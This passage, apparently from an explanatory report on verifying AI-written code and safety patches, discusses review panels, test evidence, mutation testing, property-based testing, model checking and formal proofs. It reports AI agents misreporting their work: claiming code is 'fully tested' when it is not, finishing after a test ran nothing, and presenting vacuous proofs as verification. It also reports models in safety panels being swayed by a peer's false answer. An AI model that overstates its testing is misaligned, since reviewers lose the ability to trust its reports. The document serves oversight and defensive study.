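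These figures have a serious flaw, which Stone acknowledges. The list consists almost entirely of defects that at least one model reported. It omits defects that every model missed, so models from all five companies together find 100% by construction. If the code contained another 150 defects that no model noticed, the full panel would have found about 51% of the total, and the best single model about 32%.

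A second problem is that some of the estimated benefit of adding another company's model comes from reviewing more of the work. On average, one company's models found 33.6% of the 154 defects and two companies' models found 57.1%, but no company's models reviewed everything. For example, Google's Gemini found 6 of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed (15.4%), but this enters the average as 6 of 154 (3.9%).

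The 56.5% also doesn't show that different companies' models have different blind spots, because two runs of a single model could give a similar result if its findings vary from run to run. If two reviewers each catch half of all defects, independently, they find 75% together, and two thirds of those are found by only one of them. In Song's experiment, findings varied a lot between runs. Two sessions of the same reviewer shared between 52% and 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviewers running on different models. Changing the model reduced the overlap, but much of the disagreement would have been there anyway. Stone had no repeated runs to compare.

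Because of that variation, a team that tries two reviewers on a handful of its own old bugs could easily choose the worse one. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several review systems three times on each of eight cases with a planted defect. Two of the systems used identical prompts in their first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. In another comparison, a system with two rounds found the defect in 22 runs and a system with one round found it in 14. Since the 24 runs were repeats of only eight cases, they were not independent. A test that allows for this gives p = 0.0625, while treating the runs as independent gives p = 0.017.

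Large panels also bring diminishing returns. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair, the three models found 87 errors, up from 85. In each of Kohli's text-inference tests, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the nine-judge panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. A team that can afford nine reviews would probably do better to buy one or two from the strongest model available.

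Reviewers in a panel should also record their findings before they see anyone else's. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether content was harmful, first alone and then with a supposed peer that either gave all six the same wrong answer or stayed silent. The panel's false-alarm rate was 43% when the peer stayed silent and 100% when it gave the wrong answer. Kwon found no identifiable benefit from showing a model the other company's findings before its second round. The experiments with added information in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggest that text the author supplies with the code can also sway a reviewer.

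Giving a second reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both changes in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Small models checked actions that agents proposed, such as changing a database's structure, and each check relied on a report of the system's current state. That report was sometimes out of date. It might, for example, still show an approval that someone had since withdrawn. Two checks had to agree before an action could go ahead, and the table shows how often they approved an unsafe one.

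| Second check | Same source of evidence | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The design favours an independent source, because the researchers deliberately put faults in the shared one. The effect also did not appear when they repeated the test with questions about financial documents. The independent source improved safety, but the second model rejected 62.8% of the safe actions when using it.

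Code reviewers can make the same mistakes because they read the same patch. For the robot arm, giving one of two reviewers a list of every statement that commands the motor would probably help more than replacing that reviewer with another company's model.

### What agreement shows

Agarwal spent 31 days using AI agents to look for flaws in widely used software. Early in the project, more than 80 agents endorsed a claim that OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, had a vulnerability. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending many altered copies and watching the program's responses. The attack works only if the program responds differently when the padding (filler bytes inside the encrypted data) is valid. All ten agents assigned to review the claim confirmed it, including an arbiter that ran on a stronger model.

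Another agent in a fresh session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker couldn't tell them apart. The reviewers had all assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the message's real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered copy with valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later check. From outside, that failure looks the same as invalid padding.

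The agents made the opposite mistake with lcms2, a library that manages colour in images. They unanimously dismissed a suspected integer overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. They reasoned that triggering it would take a 174 MB file, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode the verdict, and an agent with a different assignment tried other dimensions for the data and found a trigger of only 4.8 KB. The flaw is now listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-41254.

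Bayes' rule shows why ten confirmations can be worth so little. Let $D$ mean that the claimed defect is real, and $E$ that every reviewer endorses it. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\text{not } D\mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose 20% of claimed defects are real, which is close to the share of Agarwal's candidates that survived review, and a reviewer endorses 90% of real defects and 30% of imaginary ones. If ten reviewers judge independently, they are $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times as likely to all endorse a real defect as an imaginary one, so a defect they all endorse is almost certainly real. If all ten rely on the same assumption and so always give the same answer, they are only 3 times as likely to do so. Their endorsement then raises the probability that the defect is real from 20% to 43%, exactly as one reviewer's would.

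*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that models from different families can all miss the same part of a repository if nobody has shown it to them. Even unanimous approval of a patch is then no evidence that any of them checked that part.

Agreement is worth more when reviewers reach a specific finding separately. Stone reports that when models from two companies independently flagged the same line, the finding was reliably correct, although this was the team's impression and not a measured rate. A false alarm could fall on any of hundreds of lines, so two unrelated false alarms would rarely fall on the same one. The OpenSSL reviewers, by contrast, had an existing claim to confirm. Separate findings can still rest on the same misconception, as happened with the programs that used the wrong circle.

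Disagreement between reviewers is often more useful than agreement, because it gives the team something specific to check. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents searching for mathematical proofs, a Gemini model approved a flawed solution to an open problem in three of twelve cases. A GPT model rejected all three, which blocked them because both models had to approve. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved. It also found three bugs that the Claude models had missed.

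A fresh reviewer from the same model family can also catch a mistake that several agents share. Three of Agarwal's agents read the same specification and got the order of bytes in a key wrong in the same way. A stronger agent, which started without their reasoning, noticed the mistake. These cases come from one researcher, who changed the method along the way, so they show that fresh reviewers can catch errors other agents missed, but not how often they do.

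A team can't rely on reviewers to disagree on their own, since nobody objected in the lcms2 case until Agarwal intervened. Agarwal proposes an agent whose only job is to argue for findings that all the others have dismissed, but has not tested the idea. The equivalent for a safety patch that every reviewer has approved would be one more reviewer, told to assume that the safeguard fails and to describe the sequence of events that leads to the failure.

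## Using test runs as evidence in review

In the OpenSSL case, more than 80 agents agreed that a flaw existed, and three test runs showed that it didn't. Running code can settle such a dispute because the result doesn't depend on the reviewers' assumptions, but only if the test covers the disputed behaviour and the expected result is right. Guo and colleagues measured how much reviewers improve when they receive reliable test results, and how much of that improvement remains when nobody supplies the tests.

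### Three kinds of evidence

The main part of the study used 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real bugs reported in ten Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests. The agent changed no code in 16 of the failed attempts. Of the other 85, 76 left out required behaviour and 9 broke something that used to work. The agent had only twelve turns for each task, so it would probably have failed less often with more.

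Guo and colleagues divide the evidence about a patch into three kinds:

- Testimony is what the author model wrote or printed, such as its summary and the output of its own tests.
- Structured evidence is material that the review software has organised but not checked, such as warnings about work that might be missing.
- Grounded evidence is the result of a check that the reviewing side ran, such as a test.

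A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reviewed the Django patch that accepted the number 1 as a true-or-false value, voting five times on each of several forms of evidence. With the patch alone, it accepted every time. With structured evidence, it rejected every time. One of the notes was about how the check could behave oddly for 0 and 1, but others were only about the patch editing a test file and a test command failing. Correct patches also get warnings like these, and with structured evidence the same model rejected about 75% of the acceptable patches. With the official result, which included the name of the failing test, it again rejected the patch all five times, this time for the right reason.

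In one case, an agent wrote a test for its fix and tried to run it, but the test tool found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. The test therefore provided very little evidence that the fix worked, but a reviewer that saw only the new test file might assume that the test had passed.

### Reviewers with and without reliable results

On the first 32 attempts, all for Django, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects when it saw only the patch, and rejected almost no acceptable patches. With structured evidence, it caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches.

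Guo and colleagues then compared structured evidence with official test results on the other 122 attempts, of which 90 were defective.

| Reviewer model | Catch rate, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch rate, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
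| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With structured evidence, the reviewers that caught more defects generally also rejected more good patches. Llama rejected a larger share of the acceptable patches than of the defective ones, so its rejections were not evidence of a defect. With official results, GPT-4.1 improved from 69% and 62% to a perfect score, and Llama, the smallest model, did far better with them than GPT-4.1 had without them.

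These scores are an upper bound, because the official tests also determined which patches counted as defective. The reviewer already had the answer and only had to repeat it, which a short script could do. A team reviewing a new safeguard has no official tests for it.

Some models gave the wrong verdict even when the evidence contained the right answer. Llama voted five times to reject a correct PHP patch, although the evidence included a statement that the official tests had passed. The researchers examined 198 wrong rejections by the two Qwen-2.5 models and found that 173 contradicted the evidence that the model itself cited. A program should therefore act on a decisive test result without asking a model to interpret it.

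Reviewers also did much better when they knew what to look for. The researchers made 15 faulty patches, each by deleting one branch of logic from a correct fix. Telling the reviewer what was missing raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. The hints were always true, so the experiment can't show how often a reviewer would confirm a false suspicion. Still, a safety team can write its own question in advance, such as whether every motor command passes through the limiter.

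### A review process without official tests

Guo and colleagues also built a process that a real team could run. It tries cheap checks first and stops at the first one that gives a decision:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. Run a static analysis, which examines code without executing it. If the patch caused an error, such as using a name that it never defined, reject.
3. Have a model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) write a test from the bug report and the patch, and run it on the unpatched code. Discard the test unless it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched code, and reject if it fails or accept if it passes.
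4. If there is still no decision, ask Llama-3.1-8B for five votes and follow the majority, which may be "uncertain".

The second step counts only errors that the patch caused. During development, counting older errors in the same files would have led it to reject two correct patches.

The fail-first rule in the third step removes tests that would pass whatever the patch did. In one Django task, some uploaded files got permissions that let only their owner read them. The generated test uploaded a file and checked for the more open permissions the fix was supposed to set. It failed on the old code because the permissions were wrong, then passed on the patched code. The patch also passed the official tests.

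For the robot arm, the rule would discard the agent's own tests, because they fail on the old code only for lack of the limiter function they call, not because the arm moves too fast. The rule would keep a test that puts a person near the arm and requests an ordinary movement at 600 mm/s. That test fails before the patch and passes after it, so the process would accept the patch even though the recovery routine is still unprotected.

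The researchers fixed the design and then ran it once on 121 of the 122 attempts (they lost one to a storage error). It gave a decision on 89% of them, and a third of its decisions were wrong. It caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the acceptable patches (21 of 32). On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it caught 80% of the defects and rejected 67% of the acceptable patches.

Suppose the process reviewed 1,000 changes, 5% of them defective, with the rates from the 121 attempts.

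| | Rejected | Accepted | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 38 | 9 | 3 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 623 | 119 | 208 | 950 |
| Total | 661 | 128 | 211 | 1,000 |

Only about 6% of the rejections would be correct. About 7% of the accepted changes would be defective, making them no safer than unreviewed ones. The published rates imply that the process accepted 15 of the 89 defective patches (17%) and only 4 of the 32 acceptable ones (12.5%). Those counts are too small to show that accepted patches are more likely to be defective, but they give no reason to treat acceptance as evidence that a patch is sound.

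The first three steps decided only 36 of the 121 cases. Llama reviewed the other 85 in the last step and made 19 of the 21 false rejections. The researchers deliberately chose a weak reviewer, and a current model would probably do better. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 62% of the acceptable patches when it had only structured evidence, so a stronger model may not be enough.

The researchers also let GPT-4.1 search the code and run commands itself on 40 of the attempts. It reached a decision on 55% of them, and 36% of those decisions were wrong, compared with 46% for the step-by-step process on the same sample. It averaged less than one command per attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer that investigates thoroughly would perform.

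### Failing tests and passing tests

The process was right 82% of the time when it rejected a patch because a generated test failed, but only 30% of the time when it accepted one because a generated test passed.

One valid failure proves that the code breaks a requirement, but a pass shows only that the code handled the case tested. In another Django task, the generated test checked one part of the required behaviour and passed, but the official tests failed on another part. Passing a generated test also left a patch about as likely to be acceptable as before, because the 30% is close to the overall rate. About 26% of the 121 attempts were acceptable, or about 30% after the process removed those with no code changes.

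The 82% is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 70% of the remaining attempts were defective to begin with and the published figures imply only about 11 failing tests, two of which were wrong. A generated test can fail correct code because it requires too much, as one did with the Django developers' own fix. If only 5% of changes were defective, faulty tests would cause a much larger share of the failures.

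Meta has tried generated tests on everyday code changes, most of which are sound. It uses tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code, the reverse of the fail-first rule. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls these catching tests because they can catch a change that breaks existing behaviour. For example, a catching test could expose a later clean-up that disconnected the robot arm's limiter. The fail-first rule would discard that test because the old code passes it.

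*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company generates tests to catch faulty code changes. A model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. For each risk, it makes a faulty copy of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the faulty copy. The system then runs the tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% when the model instead looked for any difference in behaviour.

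Models and hand-written rules filtered out likely false alarms, and people chose which of the remaining failures to report. Of the 41 they reported to engineers, 8 (19.5%) were real bugs, and 4 of those would have caused serious failures. Even after the filtering, the 19.5% rate is much lower than 82%.

Engineers could dismiss the false alarms within minutes because they didn't have to read the test at first. They received a short question, such as whether an expression that used to be true should now be false. Even at 20% precision, a failing test is useful because it gives a person a specific input and result to judge, which a general warning that a patch looks risky does not.

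### Faults in the official tests

The figures from Guo and colleagues depend on the official tests, some of which are wrong. One of the two SWE-bench subsets they drew tasks from, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faulty tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

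In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the task description. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour that wasn't in the description. OpenAI had selected tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

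A correct patch that fails such a test counts as defective. It may even look like an omission, because it lacks the function that the test imports. If 15% of the "defective" labels were wrong in this way, a perfect reviewer would have a measured catch rate of 85%, while a reviewer that repeated the official result would have 100%. GPT-4.1's perfect score shows that it agreed with the tests, but it may still have misjudged some patches.

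A defective patch can also pass the official tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that creates plausible but wrong patches that pass these tests, then adds tests to reject them. Extra tests can expose faults that the official ones missed, but Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that such tests can also reject valid alternative patches.

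In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also reject code for reasons other than incorrect behaviour, so the number of rejections is not a count of defects.

Some of the 32 "acceptable" patches may therefore be defective, so some correct rejections may be counted as false alarms. But this can't explain most of the over-rejection. If 6 of the 32 were defective and the process had rejected all 6, it would still have rejected 15 of the other 26, or 58%.

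Replacing the benchmark hasn't solved the problem. OpenAI recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others pass incomplete work.

### Tests that agents write

Without official tests, a reviewer may have to rely on tests that already exist or that the author model wrote. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that in 64.8% of agents' Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines. A report that all existing tests pass is almost no evidence about such a change.

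The author model may not intend its own tests as proof that its code works. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. The test files contained far more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task it solved. Printing a value can help an agent understand a bug, but it doesn't make the test fail when the value is wrong.

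For each model, between 52% and 60% of the assertions required one exact result, while only 4% to 9% checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected error. Many safety rules are ranges. For example, the robot-arm agent tested that `limit(600)` equals 240, but the rule that matters is that the speed stays below 250 mm/s whatever the request.

Writing more tests didn't clearly make the patches better. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and wrote new test files in 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them in 97.6%. Chen and colleagues then told two models to write tests and two others not to. Each model solved 0 to 13 fewer of the 500 tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study shows that a reviewer shouldn't trust a patch more just because it includes a new test file. It doesn't show that testing is useless, because agents in both groups could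 still run existing tests.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would notice a fault. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is

$$M = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

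An equivalent mutant has different code but behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it.

The obvious mutant of a safeguard is one that disables it. If the robot arm's limiter returned every speed unchanged, `limit(600)` would return 600 and the agent's tests would fail, so they would kill this mutant.

A second mutant leaves the limiter intact but changes the motion file back to `motor.set_speed(speed)`. The limiter then has no effect on the arm, yet the agent's tests still pass because they call `limit` directly. A reviewer can make this change in a minute, and the result shows that the claim "Fully tested" is false.

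Mutation testing can't reveal that a recovery routine is unprotected, because the routine has no safeguard to disable. A perfect mutation score only means that the tests detect the faults planted in existing code.

Recent mutation scores for agents' tests are mixed. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for complete test suites. Each program had an average of 74 mutants, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best. Of its tests, 96% passed on the correct program, but they killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's tests killed 50.1%. Programs that the same two models wrote from these specifications passed more than 90% of the reference tests.

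The agents usually tested the main function and missed combinations of inputs. One specification let a command accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests used only one file, so the mutant passed. In another case, Opus tested a program that generates scripts for different command shells. It requested a script for one shell and checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for the wrong shell passed.

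Combining the tests of three models from different companies raised the share of mutants killed only from 54% to 59%, another sign that models miss many of the same faults. The quality of the specification mattered more. On 30 of the programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests killed 25.5% of the mutants when it had the researchers' specification and 4.0% when it had the developers' own documentation. A team that wants useful tests for a safeguard should therefore specify exactly when the safeguard must apply.

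These mutants were hard by design, since most could be killed by only one reference test each. Agents look better in a direct comparison with people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests had a mutation score of 75%, Codex's 55% and the human-written tests 57%. About 14% of both Claude's tests and the human ones were vacuous, meaning their results didn't change when a dummy replaced the code they were supposed to check.

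Mutants can also help a model write better tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which starts from a written concern. In the trial, the concern was privacy, based on faults that Meta had found in its own code. A model planted a similar fault in existing code, and another step checked that the mutant wasn't equivalent to the original. The model then wrote a test that passed on the original and failed on the mutant.

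ACH produced 571 new tests from 10,795 classes (units of code). A team that kept only tests that run previously untested lines would have discarded 277 of them, even though each of those 277 catches a fault that no existing test caught. In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

A safety team could use the same method, starting from a past incident in which a dose limit stopped working. However, ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they guard against future mistakes. If the current code is already wrong, a test may record the wrong behaviour as correct.

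### Finding the unprotected path

To expose the fault in the recovery routine, a test has to start a recovery and observe what reaches the motor. An end-to-end test does this by running the whole control program and simulating only the hardware around it:

```
scanner.simulate(person_near = true)
arm.simulate_jam()
wait until recovery ends
assert max(motor.received_speeds) < 250
```

The test fails because the motor receives a command for 400 mm/s. It also fails before the patch, and for the right reason, so it satisfies the fail-first rule. Because the test doesn't refer to the limiter, any fix that keeps the arm slow enough would pass. This avoids the fault in the SWE-bench tests that require one specific function name.

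Tests must simulate only the parts at the outer edge of the system, because a mock of the recovery routine or the motion code would hide the fault. A reviewer should check what a test replaces before relying on a passing result.

An end-to-end test covers only the movements its author thinks of. A call graph, a map of which functions call which others, can list every command to the motor. For the robot arm, a tool would trace `motor.set_speed` back to each caller and check where the speed comes from. In the recovery routine, the speed is the fixed number 400 instead of the limiter's output, so the check fails and the tool reports that routine.

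The check has to trace the speed value as well as the calls, because a function could call the limiter, ignore the result and send the original speed. A plain call graph would not reveal that error. A tool can also miss calls that are determined only at run time. Logging every command that reaches the motor during the end-to-end tests, along with the code that sent it, would expose some of these missed calls.

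Engineers can make the check much easier by putting the limit inside the only function allowed to command the motor. An automatic rule can then reject any change in which another file commands the motor directly. The reviewer has one function to examine, and the rule applies to every later pull request.

The call-graph check would miss the timeout fault because the command does go through the limiter. The end-to-end test would find it only if the test's author thought to cut the scanner's signal at the right moment.

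## Checking invariants with generated inputs and proofs

A test that cuts the scanner's signal and then has a person approach the arm would expose the stale reading. But that test checks only one sequence of events, and the speed rule is an invariant, which means it must hold in every state the program can reach. Even a small controller can reach a huge number of states, because its state depends on the order and timing of earlier events.

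To check the rule, someone first has to write it precisely. A person can arrive between two scanner readings, so suppose the engineers allow a delay of 100 ms. Let $n_{100}$ mean that a person has been near for at least the last 100 ms, and let $v$ be the speed in a command to the motor. For every command in every possible run,

$$n_{100} \Rightarrow v < 250$$

This property refers to the real person, not to the variable `person_near`. Four methods can check it, and each divides the work between an AI model and a mechanical tool.

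| Method | What the AI model supplies | What the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | A property and a description of the possible inputs | Whether any input it generates breaks the property |
| Runtime assertions | A condition at a certain point in the code | Whether the condition holds each time a run reaches that point |
| Model checking | A property and a simplified description of the system | Whether the description can reach a state that breaks the property |
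| Machine-checked proof | A specification and a proof that the code meets it | Whether every step of the proof is valid |

The tool doesn't share the AI model's blind spots, but the material it checks may contain them.

### Property-based testing

A property-based testing tool, such as the Python library Hypothesis, generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. If it generates only random speeds and random values of `person_near`, then calls `limit`, it will never find the stale reading. It has to generate sequences of events:

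```
repeat 1,000 times:
    start the simulated arm with nobody near
    repeat 3 times:
        pick one event at random:
            person arrives, person leaves,
            scanner fails, scanner recovers,
            arm jams, program requests 600 mm/s
        check every command that reaches the motor
        wait 200 ms
```

The stale reading causes a violation if the scanner fails, a person arrives and the program requests 600 mm/s, in that order. Three random events have a 1 in 216 chance of being that sequence, so a thousand random sequences will include it about 99% of the time. They will reveal the unprotected recovery routine even sooner, because that takes only a person and a jam. But the test can't find the stale reading if the list of events omits scanner failures, and an author model that overlooked them in its code could easily overlook them in the list too.

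Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this work to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent searched the code and documentation of 100 Python packages for properties the code was supposed to have, wrote and ran the tests, and decided which failures were real bugs. It produced 984 bug reports for a total of $5,474. Two of the researchers checked 50 reports chosen at random from the top-scoring four-fifths. They judged 56% valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the developers. One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should never return negative random numbers sometimes did.

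Some alarms came from properties that the developers had not intended. For example, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate, because the function also supports the Julian calendar. The study doesn't show how many bugs the agent missed, so the agent's detection rate is unknown.

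Invariant checking is well suited to catching overclaims because a reviewer can test the author model's claims directly. For example, the claim "All motor commands are now limited while a person is near" is already close to a testable property.

### What passing tests prove

If a program fails on a share $p$ of inputs, it passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of passing them all is

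$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all $n$ tests pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 200 tests, that limit is 1.5%.

A program can be far better than that and still be dangerous. Among the programs that passed the 200-test screen in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the one at the 95th percentile failed on 429 of a million inputs. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 92% of the time:

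$$(1-0.000429)^{200} \approx 0.92$$

It would take about 7,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail even once.

The calculation also assumes that each kind of input is as common in testing as in real use, and that the tests reliably detect wrong results. If a scanner cable fails once a year, a million ordinary readings may include no cable failures. A tester can generate more of them to help find bugs, but the $3/n$ limit then no longer applies to ordinary use.

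Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applies similar arithmetic to systems such as aircraft controls. Engineers may require such a system to have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

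Predicting a program's final failure rate from how the rate falls as developers remove bugs doesn't solve the problem. When Butler and Finelli applied this method to one test program, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years. Running several versions and voting on their outputs doesn't help either, because no practical experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

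This argument is weaker for software that can run in simulation, because computing is cheap. If 10,000 computers each ran the software at 100 times normal speed, they would complete $10^{10}$ hours in a little over a year. But the simulation would have to reproduce the real frequency of very rare combinations, and any change to the code would restart the count, which is a serious obstacle when agents change the code every day. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

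### Runtime assertions

An assertion is a condition that the program checks as it runs. An author model might put this one at the start of `motor.set_speed`:

```
assert speed < 250 or not person_near
```

It fails when the recovery routine commands 400 mm/s with a person near. But it doesn't catch the stale reading, because `person_near` is false and the assertion has no other information about the person. A second assertion can check the age of the reading instead:

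```
assert speed < 250 or time_since(last_good_reading) < 100 ms
```

This assertion fails whenever the program sends a fast command more than 100 ms after the last good reading, even if nobody is there. A random test then needs only two events, a scanner failure and a fast movement, to expose the fault. Assertions like this can make generated tests much more effective.

Assertions can also prevent harm in situations that nobody tested, if they run before the command reaches the motor and a failed assertion stops the arm safely. Crashing the controller may not stop the arm safely. A reviewer should confirm that the assertions are active in the delivered program, since Python, for example, removes them in optimised mode.

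### Model checking

A model checker explores every state that a simplified description of the system, called a model (not an AI model), can reach. For the stale reading, the model needs only three yes-or-no facts: whether a person is near, whether the scanner works, and whether `person_near` is true. It therefore has at most eight states. The checker starts with an empty workspace and a working scanner, tries every possible event, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more.

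One of those states has a person near, a broken scanner and `person_near` set to false. A fast command in that state breaks the rule, and the tool reports the events that led to it. Unlike random testing, the tool doesn't rely on luck to find the state. The difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact and exceeds a billion with 30 facts.

The result applies to the description, not to the code. If an AI model describes a scanner that never fails, the checker will report that the rule holds. It will report the same if the description never includes a person coming near, because the rule then has nothing to restrict. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems in this way, and grades the specifications by running the model checker. The checker can expose errors in a specification,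 but not events the specification leaves out.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover an unlimited number of states. The usual argument is that the invariant holds when the program starts and that every step the program can take preserves it. In languages such as Dafny, Lean and Verus (an extension of Rust), an AI model can write the code, the specification and the proof, and a tool then checks the proof.

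For the robot arm, the proof has to show that `person_near` is true whenever a person has been near for 100 ms. The timeout handler makes this impossible, because it can leave the variable false after a person arrives. The failed proof therefore exposes the stale reading. However, an author model might choose a much easier specification for the limiter:

```
method limit(speed) returns (safe_speed)
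    ensures person_near ==> safe_speed < 250
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a statement of what the method guarantees when it finishes. The limiter meets it, and the proof is correct. But the postcondition mentions only the variable, so the proof doesn't cover the timeout or the recovery routine.

AI models have become good at writing proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write code and prove that it met the specifications. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, most of which needed fewer than 100 lines.

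Newer systems can verify real libraries. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified a library in 11.4 hours for $467, once it had the specifications of the library's main functions. By comparison, people spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem that used agents to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs in the process.

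A proof can also be valuable when it finds no bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it ruled out whole classes of error in each verified function for every input within the proof's scope.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Calling a program "formally verified" can overstate what was proved, even when the proof is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write Dafny solutions to the HumanEval problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked basic properties, such as whether they would finish, but did not prove that their results were right. The system was designed to check results by running examples, so the problem is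 calling such programs verified without saying what the verifier proved.

A specification can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least zero. A program that always returns zero meets this specification. Their own system requires each verified component to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although faulty tests or the translation into Rust could explain some failures.

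Specifications for real bug fixes often cover too little of the program. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Without a specification, its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. Asking it to write its own specification and verify its code against it made almost no difference (83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier). With a correct formal specification, its patches passed on 94.0% to 96.2% of tasks.

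Knowing exactly what the code should do seems to have mattered more to that gain than the formal notation. The agents that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the official fixes, and a structured plain-language specification raised the pass rate further, to 97.8%, so the gain doesn't show that formal notation helps.

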